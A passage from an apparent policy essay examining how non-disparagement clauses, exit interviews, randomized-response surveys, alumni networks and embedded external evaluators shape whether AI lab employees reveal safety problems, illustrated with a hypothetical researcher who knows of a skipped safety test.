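These studies agree, but they are not independent. They rely largely on the same few laws, passed at the same time, and California dominates the data. If something else unusual happened to Californian employers in 2019, it could have biased all their results.

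### Clauses that nobody can or will enforce

Some clauses affect people even when a court would refuse to enforce them. Most of the evidence comes from non-competes, which employers still put in contracts in California and other states where they are void. In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020) surveyed 11,500 people in the American labor force. Workers with a non-compete were less likely to change jobs, and those who did tended to avoid competitors, whether or not their state enforced non-competes. Workers also cited the clause as a reason for turning down offers, even where it had no legal force.

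A survey like this can't show that the clauses caused the difference, since employers may give them to people who were going to stay anyway. The workers' stated reasons make a causal effect more plausible.

Non-competes affect employees partly through mistaken beliefs about whether courts will enforce them. In *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, Prescott and Starr (2024) asked employees whether a non-compete would be enforceable in their state. According to a review of the article on Jotwell, a site for legal scholarship, about 75% of employees in states that enforce non-competes correctly thought so, while about 70% in states that don't enforce them wrongly thought the same. Those who wrongly thought a clause was binding put less effort into looking for new jobs and thought their employer was more likely to sue them.

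Prescott and Starr then ran an experiment in which they told employees what the law said. The information changed employees' beliefs and what they said they would do, but even an unenforceable non-compete remained a factor in whether they would take a new job. The experiment measured intentions, not what people later did. Workers may also have had sensible reasons to stay cautious, since an employer can file a suit it will lose, and some people want to keep a promise even if a court wouldn't enforce it.

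*Clause and Effect* (Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, which measured behavior. The researchers worked with a finance firm that made about 14,000 offers of short contracts to freelance recruiters. Every contract contained a non-disclosure agreement. The researchers randomly left out the non-compete, put it on page seven or displayed it prominently. A competing firm later offered the recruiters work.

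Few recruiters noticed the hidden clause when they signed. Half of those who opened a contract with the clause on page seven spent at most 2.6 seconds on that page. Displaying the clause prominently made people 15% less likely to accept the job, while hiding it made no detectable difference.

At first the non-compete had no detectable effect on whether recruiters worked for the competitor, even when the contract displayed it prominently. After the first firm sent an exit message reminding recruiters of their obligations, those with a non-compete were less likely to take the competitor's work. The gap was 36% for recruiters whose clause had been prominent and 52% for those whose clause had been hidden. The evidence about the message comes from comparing behavior before and after it was sent, so it is weaker than the evidence about the clause itself. But it suggests that a reminder at exit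 can lead people to comply with a clause they barely read when they were hired.

The researchers had required that nobody enforce these clauses. The recruiters were in no legal danger, but many behaved as though they were.

Google's public statement that it doesn't enforce its clause against former staff resembles the information Prescott and Starr gave the employees they studied, so it should help somewhat. Deleting the clause should help more, because the statement probably lowers q in the decision formula without bringing it to zero. Cowgill and colleagues also tested something closer to deletion by randomly releasing some recruiters from their non-competes several months early. Those recruiters were 20% more likely to apply for a job with a competitor than the ones still waiting to be released. OpenAI's clearly worded releases should have had a similar effect, and its vaguer emails a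 weaker one.

The experiment also tested whether removing a non-compete leads to leaks. The recruiters had seen confidential material about the first firm's candidates, and the researchers could observe whether they passed it to the competitor. Removing the non-compete while keeping the non-disclosure agreement did not increase leaks, and the researchers could rule out even a small increase. A lab that dropped its ban on criticism but kept its confidentiality clause would be making a similar change, though the analogy is limited because non-competes and bans on criticism restrict different things. Still, a lab that says it needs a ban on criticism as well as a confidentiality clause to protect its secrets should have to explain why.

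### How far the results apply to AI labs

The laws gave workers the right to disclose unlawful conduct, or in two states only certain kinds of it, but employers could still forbid other criticism. A lab that dropped its non-disparagement clause entirely would allow more speech than these laws did. None of the studies isolates the effect of a clause that people sign for money when they leave, as Ines did. Most of the workers had probably signed theirs when they were hired and partly forgotten them. A clause someone signs in her last week is fresh in her mind, and the exit message in the recruiters' experiment suggests that this strengthens its effect.

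The financial stakes support the same conclusion. A Glassdoor reviewer who breaks an agreement risks a lawyer's letter or perhaps a lawsuit. Over 100 employers have sued Glassdoor to find out who wrote a review, and most failed. Ines could lose $2 million in equity, and she would find it much harder to stay anonymous because only a handful of people know about the skipped test.

Evidence from non-competes may also understate how easily a clause can silence someone. A worker who obeys an unenforceable non-compete gives up a better job, so she has a strong reason to find out whether it binds her. When a former employee obeys an unenforceable silence clause, most of the loss falls on other people, so she has less reason to pay a lawyer to check it.

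Other differences should make the effect at labs smaller. Most lab researchers are well paid, and many could afford advice that would correct the mistake 70% of workers made. They can also find another job more easily than most people. Unlike people who write Glassdoor reviews, some of them believe the danger they would be warning about threatens everyone, and they may speak regardless of what they have signed.

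The most important difference is the subject matter, which limits what a lab could achieve by dropping a ban on criticism. Reviews mostly cover pay, managers and working conditions, which workers can describe without revealing secrets. Details of a failed safety test are much closer to the information the three states left protected. Holstead and colleagues found no change in financial news, which also depends on confidential information. If a lab removed its non-disparagement clause but kept a broad confidentiality clause, outsiders would probably hear more judgments like "the leaders are careless" but not many more facts about tests.

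Removing a silence clause also has less effect on a small safety team, because everyone can guess who talked and a former employee can still lose references and friendships. This is consistent with the results, in which news increased at large companies but showed no clear increase at small ones.

Employers may also adapt to limits on silence clauses in ways that do harm. *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (Chen, Ma and Zhang, 2026) studied more than 50,000 venture-backed American startups. After states weakened non-disclosure agreements in harassment cases, the startups hired about 8% fewer women. One plausible reason is that some founders avoided people they thought might later complain. A lab that could no longer silence its safety researchers might similarly hire less outspoken people for those jobs, or tell its safety researchers less.

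Together these differences make it likely that silence clauses suppress some warnings at labs, but they leave the size of the effect very uncertain. That size strongly affects how much outsiders can infer from silence. In the earlier illustration, clauses cut the chance of an alarm at a lab with a hidden problem from 60% to 10%. If removing the clauses raised alarms by only 22%, as the laws did for mentions of harassment, that chance would rise from 10% to about 12%. An outsider who heard nothing would then put the chance of a hidden problem at about 18% instead of 19%, so even if labs dropped every silence clause, outsiders would still learn almost nothing from former employees' silence.

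## Exit interviews and farewells: what people say as they leave

A lab can ask employees about safety before they leave, and no silence clause stops them from telling their own employer what they know. Most research on exit interviews suggests that departing employees hold a lot back. Many people nonetheless believe, as Stehlík notes in *Are people during exit surveys more honest in their responses* (2024), that employees are more honest in exit surveys than in ordinary staff surveys because they have less to fear once they are leaving.

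Lefkowitz and Katz (1969) compared the reasons people gave for leaving in exit interviews with those they gave later in a questionnaire. According to König, Richter and Isak, in *Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees’ complaints*, the two sets of reasons matched only weakly. In the interviews, people withheld information and opinions and gave reasons that sounded more acceptable. Zarandona and Camuso (1985) also found that people distorted their answers. Hinrichs compared how often each reason came up in managers' exit interviews and in a later mailed questionnaire, and found no significant correlation, Giacalone reports in *Discussion Willingness in the Exit Interview* (1988).

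If a former employee answers a later questionnaire differently from her exit interview, the later answer is not necessarily the true one. Someone who has spent six months in a better job may remember the old one as worse than it was. People who return the questionnaire may also have stronger feelings than those who don't. Stehlík suggests another test, comparing each departing employee's exit answers with her answers to earlier staff surveys. This would avoid hindsight, but the employee may have been guarded both times.

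These studies are also old, and they asked why people left rather than what dangers they knew about. If Ines leaves for a better-paid job, she can explain her reasons fully and honestly without mentioning the skipped test. A lab that wants to hear about the test has to ask about safety directly.

### Who gets an exit interview

König and colleagues surveyed 164 Germans who had resigned from a job, and only 41% had been given an exit interview. Of those who resigned politely, 46% had one, compared with 21% of those who left abruptly, angrily or without explanation. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and social networks, so these percentages may not hold for German workers in general. But if labs behave similarly, they are least likely to interview the people with the most serious complaints.

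Direct supervisors conducted 81% of the interviews, which lasted 26 minutes on average. Participants rated how much several topics had come up, from 1 to 5. Their plans for the future scored 4.2, while their opinion of the employer, including what it could improve, scored 2.9. In an interview like this, the manager who skipped the test might ask Ines about her new job and never mention safety.

Some departing employees also decline exit interviews. The HPC, a British regulator of health professionals, offered them to all 22 employees who left over 13 months, and 10 accepted. It posted the questions to five people who had left in circumstances that made a meeting difficult, and none replied (HPC, 2008).

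A company's records may be poor even when departing employees answer exit interview questions. *Meaning and Measurement of Turnover* (Campion, 1991) compared a university's personnel files with information from 325 former employees and 568 supervisors and found the files deficient.

### Why people hold back

Giacalone collected earlier writers' explanations for why people aren't candid in exit interviews. Departing employees may fear retribution or worry about how they will look to a new employer. They may want to protect colleagues or leave on good terms. Some find the truth uncomfortable or too personal, and others think their supervisors don't care.

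Most of these reasons apply at least as strongly to a safety problem as to a complaint about pay. Ines can't easily describe the skipped test without exposing whoever skipped it, who may be a friend. If she raised it months ago and nothing happened, she has little reason to think raising it again will help. She may also be waiting for the lab to approve her three months' pay. But she may care much more about the danger than most people care about a former employer's pay scales, and reporting it may feel less like airing a personal grievance.

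A departing employee may be honest because she wants to help a company that treated her well, or because she wants to get even with one that treated her badly.

Giacalone tested whether feelings toward the company or toward the interviewer matter more. He asked 99 workers to imagine that they had resigned and that their personnel manager had asked for their honest views. He randomly assigned them to imagine either liking or disliking the company, and either liking and trusting the manager or disliking and distrusting him. They rated how much they would say on each of 12 topics, from 1 (nothing) to 5 (everything).

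Liking and trusting the manager made people significantly more willing to talk about eight of the topics. Their average willingness to discuss senior management, for example, rose from 3.1 to 3.7. Liking the company made them significantly more willing to talk about only one topic, the job itself. This suggests that a lab could treat Ines generously for three years and still learn little if it sends someone she distrusts to interview her. But the workers only imagined feeling this way, and they never had to say anything that could lose them a reference.

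### Asking later, or sending an outsider

Waiting a few months to hold the exit interview should reduce some of the pressure on a departing employee, because by then she has her reference and severance pay. At a private lab, though, she may still be waiting to sell her shares. The lab would have to wait until after the next tender offer to remove that pressure, and by then it might have released several more models without the test. It would do better to interview her twice, once before she leaves and again after she has sold her shares.

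An outside interviewer has no power over a departing employee's career and no friends at the company to protect. Giacalone doubted that a stranger would help, since people in his experiment opened up to a manager they liked. But he compared only liked and disliked managers, so his results can't show whether people would open up to a stranger.

Research on audits offers some support for having outsiders conduct exit interviews. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that employees may tell outside reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management, but warn that employees may also censor themselves with them. A departing employee may see an outsider whom the lab chose and pays as another part of management.

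### Giving each person deniability

A promise of anonymity gives little protection if only four people left the safety team this year. Random errors in the records can protect people even when the employer knows who took part, by making it impossible to tell who really complained.

Randomized response, which Warner proposed in 1965, lets people answer a sensitive question without incriminating themselves. Each person privately rolls a die. If it lands on 1 or 2, she answers "yes" whatever the truth is, and otherwise she answers honestly. A "yes" might only mean that she rolled a 1 or 2. König and colleagues suggest that researchers use this technique with departing employees. But people who are afraid often ignore the die and say "no", and if enough of them do this, a "yes" becomes incriminating again.

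In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested hard garbling, a method in which the survey system records every "yes" as a "yes" but changes a fixed share of "no" answers to "yes". Because the system makes the changes, the method doesn't rely on respondents following instructions to alter their own answers.

Suppose a lab asks 100 departing employees whether they know of a safety test that it skipped before a release. Ten say yes and 90 say no. The system changes 20% of the "no" answers, which is 18 of them, so the records show 28 yeses. Anyone who knows the rate of garbling can work backward to the real share:

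real share = (recorded share − garbling rate) / (1 − garbling rate) = (0.28 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.10

The lab learns that 10% of the group said yes. But if someone leaks the records and Ines's name has a "yes" beside it, the chance that she actually said yes is only 10 in 28, or 36%. The method protects her more when fewer others say yes. If she had been the only one, the records would show about 21 yeses, and that chance would be about 5%.

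Boudreau and colleagues tried this by phone with workers at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. They asked each worker whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. They randomly varied whether the system garbled the answers, whether the interviewer first chatted about family and hobbies to build trust, and whether the survey left out questions that identified the worker's team and supervisor. After excluding 102 interviews, nearly all conducted by an interviewer who had not followed the procedure, they had results for 2,143 workers.

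| | Said yes under ordinary questioning | Added by garbling | Added by friendly chat | Added by leaving out team and supervisor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Threats | 9.9% | +4.5 points | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | +4.4 points | −0.9 | +2.8 |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | +4.8 points | +1.9 | +0.5 |

Only the effects of garbling are statistically distinguishable from zero. Garbling nearly quadrupled reports of physical harassment, though from a very low level, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 7 percentage points for the increase. The weak effect of friendly chat is a reason to doubt that a pleasant interviewer is enough. The chat may even have backfired with men, since all the interviewers were women and some men may have found the small talk suspicious. Still, ten minutes of conversation can't create the trust that Giacalone asked people to imagine.

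The workers might have been responding to the reassuring script that explained the garbling, or might not have understood it. To check the first possibility, the researchers added another sensitive question without garbling. Workers who had heard the script were no more likely to answer "yes" than the others, so the script had probably not made them more trusting in general. To check the second, the researchers tested the workers' understanding. When they counted everyone who made a mistake as having answered "no", the effects shrank but remained significant.

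Garbling also revealed much more harassment than the company's own complaint channels would have. Across all the groups with garbled answers, the researchers estimated that 7.7% of workers reported sexual harassment. From the ordinary interviews, they calculated that the company's internal channels would have picked up about 1.9%. Few of the workers who reported harassment had a teammate who also reported it, so a company that waited for a second complaint before investigating would have missed most cases.

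A lab could use the method to ask whether employees know of a skipped test, an unreported incident or a false public statement. The board could use the answers to decide whether to investigate, but could not learn from them which test was skipped. Employees who added details in their own words could lose their deniability. The method also gives the same protection to honest employees and to those who lie to damage the company. Boudreau and colleagues assumed that nobody made false accusations, which seems reasonable where reporting harassment is shameful but may be less reasonable at a lab with bitter former staff.

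Small numbers are a bigger problem. If ten people leave a team and the system independently records each "no" as a "yes" with 20% probability, at least three yeses will appear 32% of the time when nobody has a concern and 56% of the time when one person does, so the board could learn little from seeing three.

The researchers reduced this problem by fixing the number of garbled records in advance, at two in every ten. Three yeses from ten people would then prove that at least one was real. But this makes a leak more dangerous. If only one of the three was real, a manager who saw the names would have a one in three chance of guessing whose it was. A lab could instead combine several teams or several years of departures, though it would learn about problems later.

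The Bangladeshi workers were nearly all current employees, and they were reporting harm to themselves, whereas a departing researcher would be reporting a danger to other people, in an industry where she may hope to work again. The experiment is a good reason to try garbling at labs, but we can't use it to predict how many more people would speak.

### Exit interviews at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have a model for asking departing employees about safety. In its *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended exit interviews and surveys to find safety issues, because people may raise concerns as they leave that they were not comfortable raising before. It also suggested that companies find a way to tell former employees how their concerns were handled. This could help with the sense of futility that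 Giacalone described. It would also let Ines find out whether the lab ever ran the test and decide whether to go to a regulator.

The NRC did not specify who should conduct exit interviews or provide a list of questions. For staff surveys and interviews in general, it recommended using people independent of the group they are questioning. It suggested asking whether workers are willing to raise safety concerns, whether the company's processes for handling concerns work, and whether managers can prevent retaliation.

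Many nuclear plants also have an employee concerns program, an office outside the normal management chain that investigates safety concerns. In its outline *SCWE Best Practices*, the NRC recommended that such an office answer to senior management, protect people's identities and have access to the documents it needs. The office should also handle the most dangerous problems first and check whether the company has to report them to the regulator. If a plant passes its exit interviews to this office, a departing worker's concern can reach senior management without going through her supervisor.

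The same outline treats exit interviews as a way to measure whether current staff feel free to speak. If many people mention a danger for the first time on their last day, the company learns that the danger exists and that its staff were afraid to report it. A lab could count these cases each year and give the number to its board.

The NRC's guidance is voluntary, and it doesn't require companies to send answers from exit interviews to their boards or to the regulator. The agency based its advice on inspections of troubled plants, reviews of successful programs and discussions with people in the industry. It gave no figures on how many hazards exit interviews had uncovered, so the evidence for them is mainly professional experience. The rule against agreements that discourage safety reports also protects nuclear workers, while AI researchers mostly lack such protection.

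It is unclear whether any AI lab asks departing employees about safety in this way, or whether their answers reach its board or an outside body. The practice would be easy to adopt. HPC reported its exit interview results to its finance and resources committee, even though it had only 10. A lab could do the same and publish its questions, its response rate, and who receives the results.

Labs could involve outsiders through the compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues propose, in which an independent organization checks whether a lab follows its own safety framework and may interview staff. The board would generally receive a detailed report. Anthropic had already committed to commissioning such reviews by 2025. If the reviewers also interviewed everyone who had recently left the safety team, Ines could, with the lab's permission, tell an outsider about the skipped test.

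### How people resign

People who feel mistreated tend to resign in more hostile ways, according to Klotz and Bolino's *Saying Goodbye* (2016). In four studies, they identified seven styles of resigning. The table shows how common the styles were in their American research, as Fradera reported in *Bridge Burning and the six other ways to quit your job* (2016), and in Germany, as König and colleagues found.

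| Style | What the person does | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| By the book | Meets the manager and explains why she is leaving | 31% | 53% |
| Perfunctory | Meets the manager but gives no reasons | 29% | 7% |
| Grateful goodbye | Thanks the employer and tries to limit the disruption | 9% | 22% |
| In the loop | Has told the manager about her plans in advance | 8% | 5% |
| Avoidant | Resigns in writing or through someone else | 9% | 5% |
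| Impulsive quitting | Leaves suddenly, without warning | 4% | 5% |
| Bridge burning | Insults or harms the employer on the way out | 10% | 2% |

Neither sample was representative, so the differences between the countries may mean little. Americans who quit impulsively or burned bridges reported more abuse from their supervisors and more unfair treatment than those who left gracefully. Klotz told Oregon State University that resigning is the one time an employee has "a chance to even the score". Bad treatment plausibly causes much of the hostility, though some people may have remembered their bosses as worse because they left in anger.

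These findings don't show that mistreated people disclose more. An employee who burns bridges may swear at her boss without revealing anything, and a grateful one may still call a regulator. Klotz and Bolino opened their article with Greg Smith, a banker who attacked his former employer, Goldman Sachs, in the *New York Times* after resigning. His case shows that a hostile exit can inform the public, but not how often that happens.

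Perfunctory resignations, in which people leave without giving reasons, may be the most worrying kind for a lab. In the American figures, they were nearly three times as common as resignations that burned bridges. Advisory Board (2019) reported that Klotz and Bolino advise managers to track how people resign over time. If three safety researchers in a row resign without explanation, the board has good reason to send someone to ask them why.

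### Respectful exits and farewells

Treating people well as they leave may reduce what they say to outsiders. In the German survey, people who had an exit interview complained less about their former employer afterward, averaging 2.0 on a five-point scale compared with 2.3 for those who didn't. People who felt the company had treated them politely and respectfully as they left also complained less, and this correlation was much stronger (−0.52).

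The interviews may not have caused any of this difference. Companies were more likely to interview people who had resigned politely, and those people may have had less to complain about. Each respondent also rated her treatment and her complaints in the same survey, so her general opinion of the employer could have influenced both answers. The scale covered complaints like those people make to friends, not reports to regulators or journalists.

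König and colleagues nevertheless advise companies to use exit interviews to improve their reputation and stay on good terms with former employees, rather than to find out why they left. This may be sensible for a company that wants to rehire people. But a lab that followed this advice could use the interview to make Ines less likely to criticize it, without asking her about the test.

We can only infer from this research how farewell messages and parting ceremonies affect disclosure. A farewell message goes to colleagues and perhaps to future employers, so its writer has most of the same reasons to be tactful as in an exit interview, and a larger audience. This is even more true of the public farewell posts that some AI researchers write, so outsiders should not take warm words in such a post as evidence that the writer has no safety concerns.

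A sincere parting ceremony might have the same two effects as other good treatment. Giacalone's experiment suggests it would make Ines more willing to tell her manager about the skipped test, and the German survey suggests it would make her less inclined to complain to anyone else.

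## Alumni networks as a channel

Former employees can pass on knowledge for years after they leave and can keep learning from friends who stayed. Nobody has measured how much safety knowledge leaves AI labs this way. Researchers studying other industries have measured how technical knowledge moves with people from job to job, mostly by counting patent citations.

### What patent citations show

An American patent lists the earlier patents it builds on. If a firm cites another firm's patents more often after an inventor moves between them, some knowledge has probably moved as well.

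*Gone but not forgotten* (Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale, 2006) used citations to estimate how much knowledge flows back to a place after an inventor leaves it. The flow was about 50% greater than if she had never lived there. Much of the extra knowledge went to the institution where she had worked, but the paper attributes this to friendships between former colleagues rather than the company's own systems for sharing knowledge. The effect was nearly twice as large when the inventor and the people citing her worked in different fields, because people in the same field have other ways to learn about each other's work.

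That estimate is for a place, which usually has many employers. In *Should auld acquaintance be forgot?*, Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010) studied individual employers. They used about 42,000 patents from 154 semiconductor firms and counted a move whenever the same inventor appeared on patents from two of the firms, which gave 450 moves between 1980 and 1994. They then checked whether the firm that lost an inventor cited the inventor's new employer more often over the next five years, controlling for alliances, similar technology and inventors who had moved the other way.

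When a firm lost an inventor to a firm in another region, its citations of her new employer rose by 25%. There was no significant effect when both firms were in the same region, perhaps because engineers there already talked in many other ways. This difference between near and distant moves is less certain than the overall effect. In three further models that compared each pair of firms with itself over time, the overall effect was significant in two, but the difference was not significant in any.

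Corredoira and Rosenkopf suggest two reasons why a firm learns from an employee who has left. Her old colleagues may keep talking to her, or her move may make them pay more attention to her new employer's work. If AI is similar, a researcher who moves between two San Francisco labs may add little to what their staff already hear from one another, while one who joins a government office in Washington could connect people who had no other link.

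The effect of a departure on the old employer also depends on whether the new one is a rival. Somaya, Williamson and Lorinkova (2008), in *Gone but not lost*, studied patent attorneys who moved between law firms and their large corporate clients. *Perhaps you should promote the poaching?* (2010), a blog post about the research, gives the sample as 123 law firms and 109 Fortune 500 companies. It reports that a firm can benefit when a client hires its people, because the firm loses an attorney's skills but gains a friendly contact who may send it work. Between rivals, Somaya and colleagues expected a firm to gain only by hiring the other's people.

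A later study by Somaya found that each hire a client made from a competitor of its current law firm was associated with about 11% less patent work for the current firm, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. This is a correlation, and a client that already planned to switch firms might have hired from the new firm for that reason. But it suggests that someone who moves from a lab to an evaluator or regulator may bring goodwill toward her old lab as well as knowledge of it.

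All of this is only indirect evidence about safety warnings. An inventor who discusses a published patent with old friends gives away little, and the friends can share something useful in return. News of a skipped test is secret and embarrassing, and a regulator has no technical tip to offer Ines in exchange. Corredoira and Rosenkopf also measured knowledge flowing back to the old employer, whereas outsiders need it to flow out of the lab. The studies make it plausible that work friendships carry knowledge between organizations for years, but they don't show whether news of safety problems spreads as easily.

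### Where lab employees go

Many people leave one lab for another. AIWI reports that William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, both formerly of OpenAI, now work at Anthropic. Such moves can make the new lab safer, because someone who has watched a test fail at one company can design a better one at the next. The public learns little from these moves, since the new lab has its own confidentiality clause. If a researcher criticizes her old lab, outsiders may suspect her of helping a competitor.

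Others join evaluators or government. Ziegler worked at METR before Anthropic, and in 2024 Paul Christiano and Jade Leung, both formerly of OpenAI, held senior posts at the American and British AI safety institutes. Some go into research and advocacy aimed at the public. Daniel Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. Before he joined Anthropic, Saunders told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe. Few lab researchers become reporters, but some do similar work, such as Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI and writes a newsletter about AI.

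A former insider can help in these jobs without revealing secrets. Suppose Ines joins an evaluator. She can't tell her new colleagues that her old lab skipped a test. But the lab's safety framework is public, so she can suggest asking every lab when it ran each test its framework promises, and on which version of the model. If her old lab can't supply a date, the evaluator learns about the gap from the lab itself. Someone without her experience might ask only whether the lab tests for dangerous abilities, and the lab could truthfully say yes.

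A former employee who helps outsiders question labs still has to be careful, because her confidentiality clause may forbid her to use what she knows as well as to disclose it. A question that follows from a public document and goes to every lab is easier to defend than one that only an insider would think of. She can also help outsiders interpret the answers, since she knows roughly how long a serious test takes and what records it produces. She can tell them when a popular fear is mistaken, which saves a small regulator time.

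### Speaking as a group

A company can easily single out a former employee who speaks alone and dismiss her as resentful. The *Right to Warn* letter of June 2024 shows how alumni can make both harder by speaking as a group. Kokotajlo and Ziegler organized it, according to an Associated Press report cited by AIWI, although they had left OpenAI three years apart. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who approached Kokotajlo after the Vox story on OpenAI's exit papers, represented the group for free. Eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind.

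"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, create an anonymous way to report concerns, support a culture of open criticism, and not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks. The last request went furthest, because dropping a non-disparagement clause would let a former employee call her old lab careless, but would not protect her if she shared confidential information to explain why.

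The six anonymous signatories were four current and two former OpenAI employees. No current OpenAI employee signed by name. With so few people the pattern could be chance, but it fits the idea that leaving makes it easier to speak openly, though not easy enough for everyone.

Outsiders learned very little new about safety from the letter, which warned of dangers up to human extinction but described no particular test, incident or decision. Platformer noted that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the *New York Times* article published the same day. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied the claim. The *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey later reported that OpenAI's board had learned of a test in India that Microsoft ran without approval from the two companies' joint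 safety board. This one checkable claim probably did more to establish Kokotajlo's reliability than the general warnings.

The letter mainly showed that a group of insiders agreed. Its thirteen signatures are weaker evidence than thirteen independent warnings, because the signatories had talked to one another and settled on a text, but they are hard to attribute to one person's grudge. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and pointed to its anonymous hotline, while Google did not respond to reporters. AIWI credits the wider episode, including the scandal over OpenAI's contracts, with influencing California's SB 53 and the federal whistleblower bill. Legislators seem to have learned more from it about what keeps insiders from speaking out than about the dangers they wanted to report.

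In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, again represented by Lessig, asked a federal court in California to accept a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk was trying to stop OpenAI from restructuring in a way that could end its nonprofit parent's control. All twelve gave their names, and four, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, had also signed *Right to Warn*.

Their brief, unlike the letter, described what OpenAI's leaders had told their staff. It explained how the company had used its nonprofit structure to recruit people, and it described a staff meeting in late 2020 at which Sam Altman called the nonprofit's oversight "paramount" for putting safety and public benefit ahead of short-term profit. OpenAI's charter was public, but only people who had worked there could say how seriously its leaders had asked staff to take it.

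The brief dealt with a commitment, which the signatories could describe without explaining how any model works. It reported no failed tests either. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and said it had decided this after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so it is impossible to tell how much the brief contributed.

### Friends, shares and the next job

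Ines's lunches with old colleagues keep her informed, which makes her more credible, but they also give her more to lose by speaking.

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that hosts some lab staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued that METR is therefore not independent enough to check Anthropic. Gyges pointed out that an accountant would generally have a conflict of interest if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing.

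I think this is a good argument for keeping particular people off particular assessments, but not for excluding everyone with friends at a lab. Many of the people who understand how labs train and test models have worked at one, so an evaluator without any of them might be independent but not know what to ask.

Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. The rule makes sense, but at a private lab it could exclude a former employee who still owns shares only because the company hasn't let her sell them.

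Much of the evidence on how the prospect of a future job influences people comes from those who move between the Pentagon and its contractors. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2008 that 52 contractors had employed 2,435 former senior and acquisition officials in 2006. It estimated that at least nine of them could have worked on the same contracts they had overseen in government. These figures show how often officials might be tempted to favor a future employer, but they don't measure how often officials did so.

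Luechinger and Moser (2014), in *The value of the revolving door*, looked at share prices instead. A company's shares rose more than usual when someone from the company won a senior Defense Department post, and they also rose when the company appointed a former defense official. Investors evidently expected these companies to benefit, though perhaps from the person's expertise rather than from favors. Favoritism is clearer in the case of Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force official who oversaw contracts with Boeing while arranging a job there. She went to prison after admitting in 2004 that she had favored the company.

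The hope of a job can also make officials tougher. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined law firms defending companies had generally been more aggressive enforcers, perhaps because this showed their skill. A government tester who hopes to join a lab might likewise want to impress it by finding serious flaws. But she can report them to the lab privately, so her ambition gives her hardly any reason to publish them.

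### Assessors inside the labs

Outsiders would depend less on former employees if they had their own people inside the labs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. Some of the worst dangers may arise earlier, while the lab uses the model internally, and many depend on the lab's procedures as much as on the model.

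Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gives the team equipment and workspace but can require it to redact some sensitive findings.

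In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

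An earlier METR exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI lost much less to redaction. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from the redactions disclosed in the report. Deeper access may produce reports that are harder for readers to check. The subject may also explain the difference, because information about the speed of a lab's research is especially valuable to its competitors.

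METR told the public something that a former employee would have struggled to disclose lawfully. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

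OpenAI's arrangements, announced in November, are more restrictive. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Altman had promised in September to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program but concluded that it did not meet that promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

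The terms differ from one assessor to another. The table compares three of them with a former employee like Ines.

| | What they can see | What they can publish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | What she remembers, plus what friends tell her | Whatever her contract and the law allow | Her knowledge becomes outdated, and she has no documents |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, with employee-like access | Its conclusions, without a company veto | Anthropic can redact evidence |
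| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff, for four months | Two reports, including an account of what it could not assess | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence and controls the use of staff conversations |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | Results on released models only | OpenAI approves the staff, decides on further access and can request redactions |

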